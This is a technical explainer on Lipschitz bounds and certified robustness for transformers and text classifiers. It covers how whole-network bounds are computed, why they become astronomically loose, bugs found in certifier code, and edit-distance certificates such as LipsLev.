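### Accuracy, data and tuning

With 0.7 billion training tokens, the best model with enforced weight limits was 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the speedrun baseline. The limits may account for only part of this gap, because the Modula baseline, named after the software of Large and colleagues, had no weight limits and was already 2 points behind. If it otherwise resembles the constrained models, the limits lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points, and the redesign and the loss of other speedrun optimizations account for the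 rest. Enforcing a Lipschitz bound of 10 lowered accuracy by 18.2 points, or nearly half of the baseline's correct predictions.

Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline only when they trained on four times as much text. They also doubled the weight limit from 8 to 16, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the data. A run with a limit of 8 on 2.8 billion tokens might also have matched the baseline, but they don't report one. They also don't report a longer run for the model with a bound of 10. More text might improve its accuracy, but the tight limits on attention would remain.

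The factor of four also depends on the baseline. Karpathy's older model needed 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss, about 3.2 times as many as the constrained model. Training of the speedrun baseline stopped once it reached the target loss of 3.28. With the 2.8 billion tokens used for the constrained model, it would probably have reached a lower loss, so the constrained model would again be behind.

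The compute needed for tuning is harder to estimate. The user has to choose the weight limit, a scale for the attention scores and a scale for the final logits, all of which affect the Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose them, so they tried many combinations. Each of the 800 Shakespeare runs took less than five minutes on one GPU, for a total of less than 67 GPU-hours. A 145-million-parameter run takes 5 to 10 minutes on eight GPUs, so a search of the same size would take between about 530 and 1,070 GPU-hours.

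Such a search would be impractical for a much larger model unless the settings carried over from small models. Large and colleagues showed that learning rates and masses can carry over, but they did not enforce weight limits. In the experiments of Newhouse and colleagues, a limit of about 2 was enough for Shakespeare, while the only web-text model that matched its baseline had a limit of 16. These results are not encouraging, but the tasks also differ, so the higher limit may be due more to the web text than to model size.

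### What remains untested

The largest gap in the evidence is between bounds of 10 and 10^105. No published result on web text uses a weight limit between 1 and 8. Accuracy might rise quickly once the limit passes 1, as the Shakespeare results suggest, or it might stay low until the bound is enormous. The published runs don't show whether a model could reach 30% accuracy with a bound of 1,000 or would need one of 10^80.

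It is also unclear why a low bound did so much more harm on web text than on Shakespeare. The web model has 12 layers instead of 3, it predicts from many thousands of possible tokens instead of a few dozen characters, and its task requires much more general knowledge. Training the 3-layer model on web text, or a 12-layer model on Shakespeare, would help separate the effect of depth from that of the task.

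The table also cannot show which part of the redesign lowers accuracy. Besides limiting the weights, Newhouse and colleagues changed the residual connections, attention scale, activation function and initial weights. They removed the normalization layers, some learned scale factors and a set of shortcuts between distant layers, and restored an attention layer that the speedrun had dropped. Kim and colleagues changed one part at a time, which made their much smaller experiment easier to interpret.

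Small differences between the constraint methods are uncertain as well. Newhouse and colleagues report a variance of 0.0008 in the final loss, or a standard deviation of 0.028. The soft cap beat spectral normalization by only 0.015, which could be chance. The hard cap's loss was higher by 0.243, which is much too large a gap for that variation to explain.

### Later work

The runs are small enough for others to repeat, and the training logs include the full source code. The public repository has the best Shakespeare transformer but none of the web-text models. As of early December 2026, no independent replication was known, nor was any larger language model with an enforced bound on the whole network. The theoretical work of Furuya and colleagues does not test the training results.

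Researchers have adopted spectral limits mainly to stabilize Muon. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) includes a proof of concept on the MLP layers of nanoGPT. It also offers an explanation for why weights grow under Muon. If rescaling a layer's weights does not change the network's output, as can happen when normalization follows the layer, larger weights receive smaller gradients. Under plain gradient descent, growth therefore slows as the weights get larger. Muon's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so the overall size of the weights grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

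*Musec* (2026) measured weight growth in NanoGPT-Medium, trained on FineWeb with a high learning rate of 0.2. Under ordinary Muon, the spectral norms of the attention and MLP matrices rose to between 300 and 400 and fluctuated widely. Two methods that clip singular values inside the optimizer kept them below 10. This supports the view that spectral control can prevent runaway weights in a somewhat different setup. These results do not provide a Lipschitz bound for the network, and norms just below 10 would not imply a small one, since the web-text models with a norm limit of 8 had bounds above 10^100.

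## How the bound for a whole transformer is computed and how loose it is

Newhouse and colleagues calculated the bounds above 10^100 for the web-text models from the norms of the weight matrices, without running the models on any text. Each bound limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. The bounds hold for every sequence of vectors with an RMS norm of at most 1, which includes the embeddings of all real texts.

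### The algorithm

The calculation goes through the layers twice, first to bound how large the vectors can get and then to bound how much they can change. The size bounds have to come first because attention can be more sensitive when its inputs are larger.

In the first pass, each token starts with an embedding of norm at most 1. Attention outputs weighted averages of the value vectors, which are never longer than the longest value vector, so an attention block can lengthen vectors only through its value and output matrices. An MLP can multiply a vector's norm by at most the product of its two matrix norms divided by 1.1289, because GELU never increases a number's absolute value and the rescaled version divides GELU's output by 1.1289. The residual connection then adds the old vector, with weight 1 − α, to the block's output, with weight α. If the old vector has a norm of at most s and the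 block can multiply that norm by at most m, the new vector has a norm of at most (1 − α)s + αms. In the 145-million-parameter model, α is 1/24.

The second pass starts with a Lipschitz bound L of 1 and updates it at each residual connection:

L := (1 − α) · L + α · L · L_block.

The first term covers the part of a change in the input that skips the block, and the second covers the part that goes through it. L_block is the block's Lipschitz bound. This algorithm uses each block's own norms, so its result is somewhat tighter than that of Qi and colleagues' theorem for LipsFormer, which applies the largest norm of any block to all of them.

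For an MLP, the paper sets L_block to the product of the two matrix norms divided by 1.1289. This division appears to be a mistake, because the rescaled GELU already has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the MLP's bound is just the product of the norms. The division is correct in the first pass, which concerns the size of the vectors, not the slope. The mistake has little effect. Correcting it over 12 MLP blocks would raise the bound by a factor of at most 4.3, so 10^264 would become at most 10^264.6. The bound of 10 would rise by about 6%.

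### The bound for attention

Theorem C.1 of the paper covers attention that divides its dot products by d, the number of entries in each query. Write |q|, |k| and |v| for the largest RMS norm of any query, key and value. Attention then has a Lipschitz bound of

max(1, |v| · max(|q|, |k|)),

where the size of a change is the sum of the changes in the queries, keys and values.

The proof has two parts because a change can reach the output through the values or through the attention weights. If only the values change, each output is still a weighted average with the same weights, so it moves no further than the values do. This gives the 1 in the formula. If the queries or keys change, the total change in one token's weights is at most |k| times the change in the queries plus |q| times the change in the keys. Those weights multiply the values, so this bound is multiplied by |v|.

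If all three norms are at most 1, the bound is 1. If they are 16, it is 256.

In a transformer, one vector supplies the query, key and value through three matrices. Suppose these matrices and the output matrix all have norm w, and the incoming vectors have norm at most s. A change in the input can then cause a combined change 3w times as large in the queries, keys and values. The block's scale factor of 1/3 cancels the 3, and the output matrix contributes another w. The bound for the whole attention block is therefore

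w² · max(1, w²s²).

If w is the norm of the weight matrices and s is the size of the incoming vectors, then once ws exceeds 1, the bound for attention grows as w⁴s², while the bound for an MLP grows only as w² and doesn't depend on s.

Dividing by the usual √d instead of d would make the bound larger still. With 128 entries per head and large norms, each attention block's bound would be 11.3 times larger, which compounds to almost 13 orders of magnitude over 12 blocks.

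### Where the exponent of 264 comes from

The model that matched the speedrun baseline had a weight limit of 16. The table shows the results of applying the algorithm to 12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs, with every matrix norm at exactly 16. The calculation uses the paper's formula for the MLP and ignores the output matrix.

| After | Limit on vector norm | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 |
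| First attention block | 4.5 | 2,732 |
| First MLP | 47 | 28,400 |
| Second attention block | 212 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Second MLP | 2,207 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| Twelfth MLP | 1.2 × 10^20 | 10^274 |

The first attention block raises the bound by a factor of 2,732. The second has identical weights but raises it by a factor of 6 million, because its inputs can have a norm of up to 47 instead of 1, and the theorem's bound grows with the square of that norm. By the twelfth attention block, the limit on the input norm is about 2.5 × 10^18, and this block alone multiplies the bound by 10^40.

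About 221 of the 274 powers of ten in the bound come from the squared norm of the vectors entering attention. The attention weights contribute 41 and the MLPs 12. If the vectors entering every attention block had a norm of at most 1, the same weights would give a bound of about 10^53.

The result is close to the published 10^264 if the calculation of vector size includes the factor of 1/3 by which the attention block multiplies its output. The paper's formula for vector size leaves this factor out, and following the formula literally gives 10^328. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but the second is needlessly loose. The published numbers probably include the factor, because with a weight limit of 8 the calculation gives 10^137 with it and 10^176 without it, and Newhouse and colleagues report 10^134 for spectral normalization.

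Small differences in the norms could account for the remaining gap. Norms of 15.3 instead of 16 would give a bound of 10^264, while the roughly 10% overshoot of spectral normalization would raise the bound to 10^296. The soft cap model had the same limit of 8 but a published bound of 10^110, which fits norms of about 6.7. Norms that low are plausible because the soft cap can shrink weights more than necessary, but the models may also have used different attention scales.

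The bound grows faster with depth than it would if each layer only multiplied it by a fixed factor, because each extra layer also enlarges the vectors that all later attention blocks receive. Doubling the number of layers to 24, with α reduced to 1/48, raises the estimate from 10^274 to 10^754.

When every norm is 1, this growth disappears. No vector can have a norm above 1, every block has a bound of 1, and each residual connection leaves L unchanged, so only the scale applied to the final logits raises the bound.

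Removing normalization layers lowers the provable bound when the weights are small but makes it much larger when they are large. An RMSNorm before each block would keep the norm of the incoming vectors at or below 1, but with a gain of 1 and ε = 0.00001 it would also multiply each block's bound by 316. Adding it would reduce the total bound from 10^274 to about 10^113 with weight norms of 16, but raise it from 1 to about 10^27 with weight norms of 1.

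### What the activations show

Newhouse and colleagues suspected their bounds were loose because the models' activations stayed small. They recorded the largest entry of any activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | none | 1,464 |
| Soft cap, limit 8 | 10^110 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization, limit 16 | 10^264 | 160 |
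| Spectral normalization, limit 8 | 10^134 | 103 |
| Hard cap, limit 8 | 10^105 | 71 |
| Retrained LipsFormer | 10^130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization, limit 1 | 10 | 14 |

A vector's RMS norm never exceeds its largest absolute entry, so no activation in the model with a limit of 16 had a norm above 160 on this batch. The algorithm allows norms up to about 10^20. The first pass therefore greatly overestimates the norms of the vectors that real text produces, and the second pass squares this overestimate in every attention block.

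Using the measured sizes would still not give a useful bound. If no query, key or value ever had an RMS norm above 160, which the batch doesn't prove, Theorem C.1 would give a bound of 25,600 for attention in every layer. The bound for the whole network would then be about 10^77, because it multiplies the bounds of 24 connections.

Activation size also doesn't measure the Lipschitz constant, which depends on how much the output changes as the input changes, not on how large the output is. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. Activation size doesn't follow the bound in the table either, since the soft cap model had larger activations than the model with a bound 10^154 times as high. Weight limits also don't explain all of the drop in activation size from the speedrun baseline, because the Modula baseline had no weight limits and its largest activation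 entry was already about 100 times smaller.

### Searching for a lower bound

To measure how loose the calculated upper bound is, one can search for inputs where the model is very sensitive. At any input, the most the model can stretch a very small change is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the input. The largest norm found is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the constant lies between that norm and the calculated upper bound.

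Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The lower bound was the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 images, and the upper bound was the product of the layers' bounds. The two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10^27 before training.

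A lower bound from ordinary images could miss a much steeper point elsewhere. To check this on the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and tested a million blends of them. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. In a small example with two-dimensional inputs, they could search almost the whole range. The training points gave a lower bound of 136, a million densely spaced points gave 144, and the upper bound was 389. These results suggest the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the constant that matters for typical data. They are weaker evidence about unusual inputs, which a certificate also has to cover.

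The method takes a lot of computation. Evaluating one Jacobian for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes almost as much as training the network once. Khromov and Singh also computed lower bounds for an image transformer, but they could not compare them with an upper bound because standard attention has no global one.

Optimization can look for steep points more directly than sampling. Kim and colleagues used it on L2 attention and noted that a gap between the upper and lower bounds could mean either that the upper bound is loose or that the search stopped at a local peak. These causes would be much harder to tell apart for a 24-block network than for their single layer with one-dimensional tokens. Newhouse and colleagues did not report such a search, so the true constant of their model could be anywhere from a modest number to 10^264.

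Results for TinyLlama, a pretrained language model with 1.1 billion parameters, give a rough idea of how loose the bound is for text models. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, estimated Lipschitz bounds of about 160,000 to 600,000 per block for five of the model's 22 blocks. In a separate experiment, Andric scaled the output of the MLP in block 15 down to a third. The largest resulting change was 4.26 at that block and 42.23 at the end of the network, about ten times as much. If each of the six later blocks had a bound of 160,000, the product of their bounds would allow an amplification of about 10^31.

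This comparison shows only how one edit spread on a small set of prompts, and another change of the same size could grow far more. The block bounds are also uncertain because Andric calculated the attention part from weight norms alone, which cannot bound the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention unless input size is limited.

### Bounds that use the attention pattern

Accounting for how the attention weights are distributed can tighten the bound for attention. If a token gives nearly all its weight to one other token, or spreads it evenly over many, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights. The effect is largest when two tokens share the weight equally.

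Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, turned this into a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest weights that a token assigns. The local sensitivity of softmax is then at most

g = p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂).

The formula gives 0.5 when two tokens each have half the weight, 0 when one token has all of it, and about 0.005 when 196 tokens share it equally. For weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it gives 0.375, which is exact, while an earlier formula that uses only p₁ gives 0.5. On attention patterns from ViT-L, a large image transformer, the new formula exceeded the true value by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the earlier one.

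For one attention head, the resulting bound on the slope at a given input is

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · max g),

where X is the matrix of input tokens, P is the table of attention weights, V and A are the same weight matrices as in Castin and colleagues' theorem, and max g is the largest g of any token. The bound still contains the square of the input size, but a concentrated or very even pattern can make the factor beside it tiny.

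Yudin and colleagues compared their bound with earlier ones on 5,000 ImageNet images of 196 tokens each, and theirs was the tightest in every head and layer of ViT-L. In the worst case, their bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens n, faster than the √n growth of Castin and colleagues' bound. Yudin and colleagues also tightened the √n bound by a factor of up to about 1.7. For 100 tokens of length 10 and matrices of norm 1, it falls from 3,468 to 2,010.

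They then used the formula in a training regularizer, JaSMin, which finds the largest g in each attention head and adds the sum of their logarithms to the loss. This pushes attention towards patterns that are either very concentrated or very even. A second version instead pushes each token's attention to spread over at least k others. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a pretrained image transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

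| Training | Unchanged images | Four-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1 | 27.5 | 2.1 |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.8 | 32.6 | 3.6 |
| JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.1 | 30.3 | 2.5 |

JaSMin also lowered the network's slope at the test images. But the stronger attack, AutoAttack, still fooled the network on more than 96% of the images, so the practical gain was small. JaSMin is a penalty and doesn't enforce a limit. It may also slow learning, because the patterns that make attention insensitive also shrink the gradients of the query and key weights. The second version doesn't work directly with the masked attention of language models, since the first few tokens have fewer than k others to attend to.

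### Other ways to tighten the calculation

Luo and colleagues describe SeqLip, a method by Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman that estimates how closely the directions of greatest stretch in neighbouring matrices line up, instead of assuming they line up perfectly. For wide layers whose directions are random and independent, it lowers the bound by a factor of π for each pair of neighbouring matrices. Over a chain of 48 matrices, that would lower the bound by a factor of about 10^23. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so the real improvement may be smaller, and even the full reduction would only bring a bound of 10^264 down to 10^241.

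Semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, can account for more of the interaction between layers than multiplying their separate worst cases does. LipSDP, by Mahyar Fazlyab and coauthors, uses the fact that the slope of an activation function stays within a fixed range, which is 0 to 1 for ReLU. The method writes this restriction as a quadratic inequality for every neuron, then uses a solver to find the smallest Lipschitz bound consistent with all the inequalities, for the whole network at once.

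The size of this problem grows with the number of inputs and neurons. Khromov and Singh avoided such tighter estimates because the computation would have restricted them to small datasets such as MNIST or, at most, CIFAR-10. The method also assumes that the matrices are separated by activation functions applied to each entry. An MLP block has this form, but attention does not, because it multiplies its inputs together. A tighter bound on the MLPs alone could remove at most 12 of the 274 powers of ten in the worked example. Newhouse and colleagues mention LipSDP as a possible improvement but leave it to future work.

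Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is possible only for small networks. LipMIP does so for ReLU networks, in norms other than the Euclidean one, by treating each neuron as a choice between on and off. Luo and colleagues report that even approximating the constant is hard in general, assuming, as is widely believed, that certain logic problems take exponential time. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a good bound for a network designed to be easy to analyze, as the model with weight norms of 1 shows.

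### What a local bound gives up

Yudin and colleagues' formula bounds the slope at one input, but a certificate needs a bound that holds for every input within its radius, which can be much larger. In the earlier example with one-number tokens, the formula gives a bound of about 1.4 when the tokens are 1, 100 and −100, but the slope rises to 6,667 when the first token moves to 0. A certificate with a radius of 1 would therefore need a bound of at least 6,667.

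Yudin and colleagues note that their bound extends to some neighbourhood of the input, because the attention weights change continuously. Using it for a certificate would require knowing the size of that neighbourhood and the largest value of the bound within it. In a deep network, the region the bound must cover also grows from layer to layer. If the first few layers can make a change 1,000 times larger, the next layer's bound has to hold over a region 1,000 times as wide.

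A local bound must also be recomputed for each new input, and it depends on the chosen radius. A developer can't set it before training, as they can set a global bound by limiting the weights. But a local bound excludes vectors that no nearby input could produce, and most of the 10^264 comes from including such vectors.

### When the certifier itself is wrong

Even a tight bound is unreliable if the program that computes it makes mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the code for the certification method GloRo.

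The false MNIST certificates mentioned earlier came from a bug in how the program calculated Lipschitz constants when weights are very small. The researchers took an ordinary network and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network was as easy to fool as before, but the program calculated a tiny Lipschitz constant. Attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

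A second bug made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal. Such an output has no margin, so the correct radius is zero. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that produces all zeros, and the program would certify it at any radius. The third bug was that rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights into exactly zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code. Their program first computes the norm of each weight matrix with Gram iteration, because power iteration can underestimate it. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals.

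The program also computes a separate bound for each pair of answers. The difference between two scores depends on the difference between two rows of the last matrix, so the program multiplies the length of the row difference by the norms of all the earlier matrices. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), their difference has length 0.14. The general formula would instead use √2 times the norm of the whole matrix, which is 1.9 and makes the certified radius more than 13 times smaller.

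The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks, not transformers, and the researchers acknowledge that some rounding problems remain. These problems would be more serious in the web-text models of Newhouse and colleagues, which do many of their matrix multiplications with only 8 bits per number. Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, which has no finite Lipschitz bound because its output jumps at each step. The calculated bound therefore applies to the model with exact arithmetic. A certificate for the model as it runs would also need to bound the total rounding error and subtract its effect from the margin.

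## What a bound says about changing a word

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a small change to a network's input vectors can affect its output, but a writer can't change a word by a small amount. An edit replaces, adds or removes whole tokens, and each replacement swaps one embedding for another that may be far away. A certificate is useful for text only if its radius covers the embeddings that a realistic edit could introduce. Among the web-text models of Newhouse and colleagues, the one with a bound of 10 is the most likely to meet this condition.

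### Swapping one token in the model with a bound of 10

Newhouse and colleagues give enough definitions to work out the effect of swapping a word, though they don't calculate it themselves. Their appendix describes rescaling every embedding to RMS norm 1 after each training step. Two such embeddings at right angles are √2, or about 1.41, apart in the same norm. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the distance between random embeddings is nearly always between 1.3 and 1.5.

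The distance between two texts is the largest RMS change in the embedding at any position. Swapping one token for another whose embedding is at right angles to it therefore gives a distance of 1.41, and swapping every token in this way gives the same distance. A certificate wide enough to cover one such swap would also cover swapping every token. If no two embeddings were more than 1.41 apart, the model would then have to predict the same next token after every text of the same length.

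If a network has no bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication), no text can have a certified radius above 1. The bound also covers an input in which every vector is zero, although this input is not a text. Every layer turns zeros into zeros, so all the logits are 0 and no token is ahead of the others. Every text is at distance 1 from this input, because its embeddings have norm 1, so a radius above 1 would include it. The bound therefore cannot certify that a prediction stays the same after a swap of distance 1.41.

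This limit doesn't depend on the size of the Lipschitz bound, so it holds even though the published figures have changed. Newhouse's May 2025 thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, gives a bound of 600 for a model with the same 21% accuracy, 4 instead of 2 for the Shakespeare model, and 10^274 instead of 10^264 for the model that matches the baseline.

Actual radii are far below 1. The bound uses the RMS norm for the logits too, and GPT-2's vocabulary, which the speedrun uses, has about 50,000 tokens. An RMS change of 1 across 50,000 logits has a Euclidean length of 224, and in the worst case all of it falls on the top two logits. The margin then has to exceed √2 × 224 × 10, or about 3,160, times the distance moved. A margin of 10 makes the top token 22,000 times as likely as the runner-up, but it certifies a radius of only 0.003.

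A separate bound for each pair of tokens, like the one in Tobler and colleagues' program, would be tighter. If the rows of the last matrix have length about 1, the factor falls from 3,160 to about 390. The same margin then certifies a radius of 0.026, still far smaller than 1.41.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The main text of the paper describes embeddings with norm at most 1, not exactly 1, so some could be shorter. Two embeddings of norm 0.5 at right angles are only 0.71 apart, and if another token in the text has norm 1, the zero input is still at distance 1. The zero input would then not rule out a certificate for the swap, but the general formula would require a margin of about 2,240.

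Newhouse and colleagues state that their image MLPs and Shakespeare transformers have no biases, but don't state this for the web-text models. With biases, a model could have a top token for the zero input, such as "the". The radius could then exceed 1 only for texts after which the model also predicts "the", so the limit of 1 would still apply to almost every other prediction.

The assumption about right angles matters more, because training may move the embeddings of related words closer together. Two embeddings of norm 1 are less than 1 apart when the angle between them is below 60 degrees. At 26 degrees the distance is 0.45, so a certificate for a swap between near-synonyms is possible in principle. The certificate would need a margin of about 1,420 by the general formula, or about 175 by the formula for pairs, and ordinary predictions have far smaller margins. The weights released in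 *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* do not include this model, so they can't be used to measure how close its synonyms are.

The Shakespeare transformer with a bound below 2 comes closer to certifying a swap, because it chooses between only 65 characters. Its margin has to exceed about 23 times the distance between the two inputs, so a margin of 5 certifies a radius of 0.22. If its embeddings also have norm 1, that margin is still too small to certify any swap between characters whose embeddings are at right angles.

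### Why a bound of 10^264 certifies nothing

For the model that matched the speedrun baseline, even a margin of 100 would certify a radius of only about 3 × 10^−265. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10^−45, so any change a computer could make to an embedding in that format would fall outside the radius. The certificate therefore covers only the unchanged text.

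The Lipschitz bound also rules out nothing that a crude limit on the size of the outputs doesn't already rule out. The algorithm that produced the bound first limits the norm of the vectors after the last layer to about 10^20. The final matrix has norm 16, so the unscaled logits of any two texts can differ by at most about 4 × 10^21. The Lipschitz bound allows a difference of 10^264 for a single swap of distance 1.41.

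Without biases, the logits of any text have an RMS norm of at most 10, so the logits of two texts could differ by up to 20. If the texts differ by one word, and the two words' embeddings are at right angles, the Lipschitz bound of 10 limits the difference to 14.1. This restricts the model's behaviour, but it is too weak to guarantee that the top answer stays the same.

### Counting edits instead of measuring vectors

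A useful certificate for text needs a distance in which one edit counts for less than a complete rewrite. The **Levenshtein distance** has this property because it counts the fewest single-character replacements, insertions and deletions that turn one text into another. The distance from "cat" is 1 to "cart" and 3 to "dog".

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses this distance to build LipsLev, a certified text classifier that Brau and colleagues describe as a first step in bringing Lipschitz certificates to language. Because a network's inner layers produce sequences of vectors, not characters, the paper extends the Levenshtein distance to the **ERP distance**. When two sequences are aligned, each pair of vectors adds the distance between them to a total, and each unpaired vector adds its length. The ERP distance is the smallest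 total that any alignment gives. For the sequences (2, 7) and (2, 1, 7), the best alignment pairs the 2s and the 7s and leaves the 1 unpaired, so the distance is 1. If each character is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and length is measured by the largest entry, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

The classifier turns each character into an embedding and passes the sequence through convolutional layers with ReLU activations. It then adds up the vectors at all positions and multiplies the total by a final matrix to get one score per class. The theorem limits how much a single edit can change the gap between the scores of classes a and b. The limit is the product of three kinds of factors:

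- **The embeddings** contribute the larger of two numbers, the length of the longest embedding and the greatest distance between any two. The first covers insertions and deletions, and the second covers replacements.
- **Each convolutional layer** contributes the sum of the norms of its filter matrices. A filter that spans five characters has five matrices, because each vector affects up to five outputs.
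- **The final matrix** contributes the length of the difference between its weights for a and its weights for b.

If the embeddings contribute a factor of 1.5, two layers contribute 2 and 3, and the final matrix contributes 0.5, one edit can change the gap by at most 1.5 × 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. A gap of 10 then certifies two edits, since 10/4.5 is about 2.2, which rounds down to 2. The certified radius is the smallest radius over all rival classes.

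Abad Rocamora and colleagues keep these factors from growing by dividing each layer's output by the layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz. The certified number of edits is then at least the margin, rounded down. Because the classifier sums over positions, a long article can build up a large margin from many small contributions, while each edit changes the sum by only a limited amount. The web-text transformers lack this advantage because their distance doesn't depend on how many tokens change.

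Earlier deterministic methods had a similar problem. Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. If an attacker may replace any character at any position, the limits on the embeddings have to include every text of that length, which makes verification impossible, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out. Some researchers therefore allow only swaps from short lists of synonyms. Others run part of the network separately for every possible single edit, which can take tens of thousands of runs for a long text. LipsLev needs one run, handles insertions and deletions, and was four to seven orders of magnitude faster in the experiments.

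### What LipsLev certifies

On AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics, LipsLev classified 38.80% of articles correctly with a certificate for one edit and 13.93% with a certificate for two. Nearly two thirds of the articles certified for one edit therefore had no certificate for two.

Because the four topics are equally common, a classifier that always answered "sports" would be right for 25% of articles. No edit could change its answer, so its certified accuracy would be 25% at every distance. LipsLev, whose answers do depend on the article, has a certified accuracy above 25% at one edit and below 25% at two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested LipsLev on film reviews and fake news, and report that no other method in their comparison could certify more than one edit.

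LipsLev is a convolutional model, and its proof doesn't carry over directly to transformers. In a convolutional layer, a changed character affects only a few neighbouring outputs, and the filter matrices stay the same. In attention, an inserted token takes some weight away from all the others, so every output may change, and with dot-product attention the change has no global bound. Abad Rocamora and colleagues believe their method can extend to more complex models, but their theorem covers only the convolutional design.

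Randomized smoothing can certify large language models without such a theorem, because it treats the model as a black box. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, certifies a radius measured in replaced tokens. Its distance compares texts position by position, so the certificate does not cover insertions or deletions. Smoothing also gives no information about the model's Lipschitz constant.

### A certificate for the last two layers

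Some Lipschitz certificates apply to transformers that classify text, but only to part of the network. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct a classifier's mistakes by changing only one matrix, in the dense layer just before the final classification layer. A solver looks for a small change that corrects a chosen set of wrong answers while preserving a chosen set of right ones.

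The repaired answers then have a positive margin, which gives a certified radius of

margin / (2 · ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖),

where W is the repaired matrix and W_c is the matrix of the final layer. With norms of 10 and 2, a margin of 4 would certify a radius of 0.1. The formula divides by 2 where √2 would be enough, so it errs on the safe side. It also assumes that the activation function between the two matrices is 1-Lipschitz.

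This radius is valid for the vector that enters the repaired layer, after all the attention blocks, but it certifies nothing about edits to a text. Changing a word may move that vector by much more than the radius, and guaranteeing a limit on that movement would require a Lipschitz bound for the rest of the transformer. Someone could instead run the transformer on a particular edited text and measure how far the vector moves, but by then only two small layers remain, and running them gives the exact answer with almost no further computation.

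Hsu and colleagues also tested whether repairs helped against attacks that the solver had not seen. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning methods by up to 18.8 percentage points. The evidence that the repairs generalize comes from these tests, not from the certificate.

### When the tokens change and the text does not

The same text can have several tokenizations, which also makes changed tokens harder to count. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which may be a single token or the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". A tokenizer normally picks the same split every time, but an attacker with direct access to the model's input can choose another.

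The edit distance used for such changes counts inserted tokens and ignores deletions. Splitting "revolution" from one token into four therefore gives a distance of 4, while merging the four back into one gives a distance of 1, although no characters change in either case.

These invisible changes can affect a model's answers. Steger and colleagues gave Llama-8b ten solved examples and then a question whose tokens they had split at random, with about three splits for each original token. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on questions about the letters in words, and from 78.2% to 73.8% on simple science questions. It fell only slightly, from 81.4% to 80.2%, on a test of physical common sense. All these questions would count as heavily edited under a certificate based on the number of changed tokens. LipsLev avoids this problem because it works on characters.

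Steger and colleagues also bound the effect of token edits, but only for a one-layer transformer with 1-Lipschitz activations. The Llama models they tested have many layers, and their MLPs have no global Lipschitz bound because they multiply two functions of the input. The result therefore does not certify any answer from these models, though it may help explain why training on random splits made them more robust in the experiments.

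### Whether language should be smooth

One objection to this approach is that small edits can reverse the meaning of a text. Inserting "not" into "the treatment is safe" adds one token and should change the answer to a question about safety. Adding two letters turns "legal" into "illegal", and adding one turns "moral" into "amoral". A model that ignored all small edits would get many such cases wrong.

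A Lipschitz bound still allows a model to respond to small edits. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier like LipsLev correctly gives opposite answers to two texts that are one edit apart. The gap between the two class scores changes sign from one text to the other but can change by at most 1, so the two margins add up to at most 1. Both margins are therefore below 1, and neither text gets a certificate for even one edit.

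The objection therefore concerns confidence more than correctness, and how much it matters depends on the task. A topic classifier can be insensitive to negation because a negation rarely changes the topic of a news article. But a language model's predictions must be sensitive to nearly every word. For example, replacing "France" with "Spain" should change the word predicted after "the capital is".

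The bound of 10 easily allows such reactions, since it lets a swap of distance 1.41 change the gap between two logits by up to about 4,500. So the need to reverse predictions doesn't explain that model's low accuracy, which more likely comes from its tight weight limits and the nearly even attention they produce.

The usual reply to the objection is that people want robustness only to certain edits. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) considers changes that leave the meaning the same to a human reader, such as a different prompt layout, invisible characters or keyboard typos. A certificate for a fixed list of such edits would not have to cover edits involving the word "not". But a Lipschitz certificate covers every input within a given distance of the original, so the distance measure would have to separate harmless edits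 from harmful ones.

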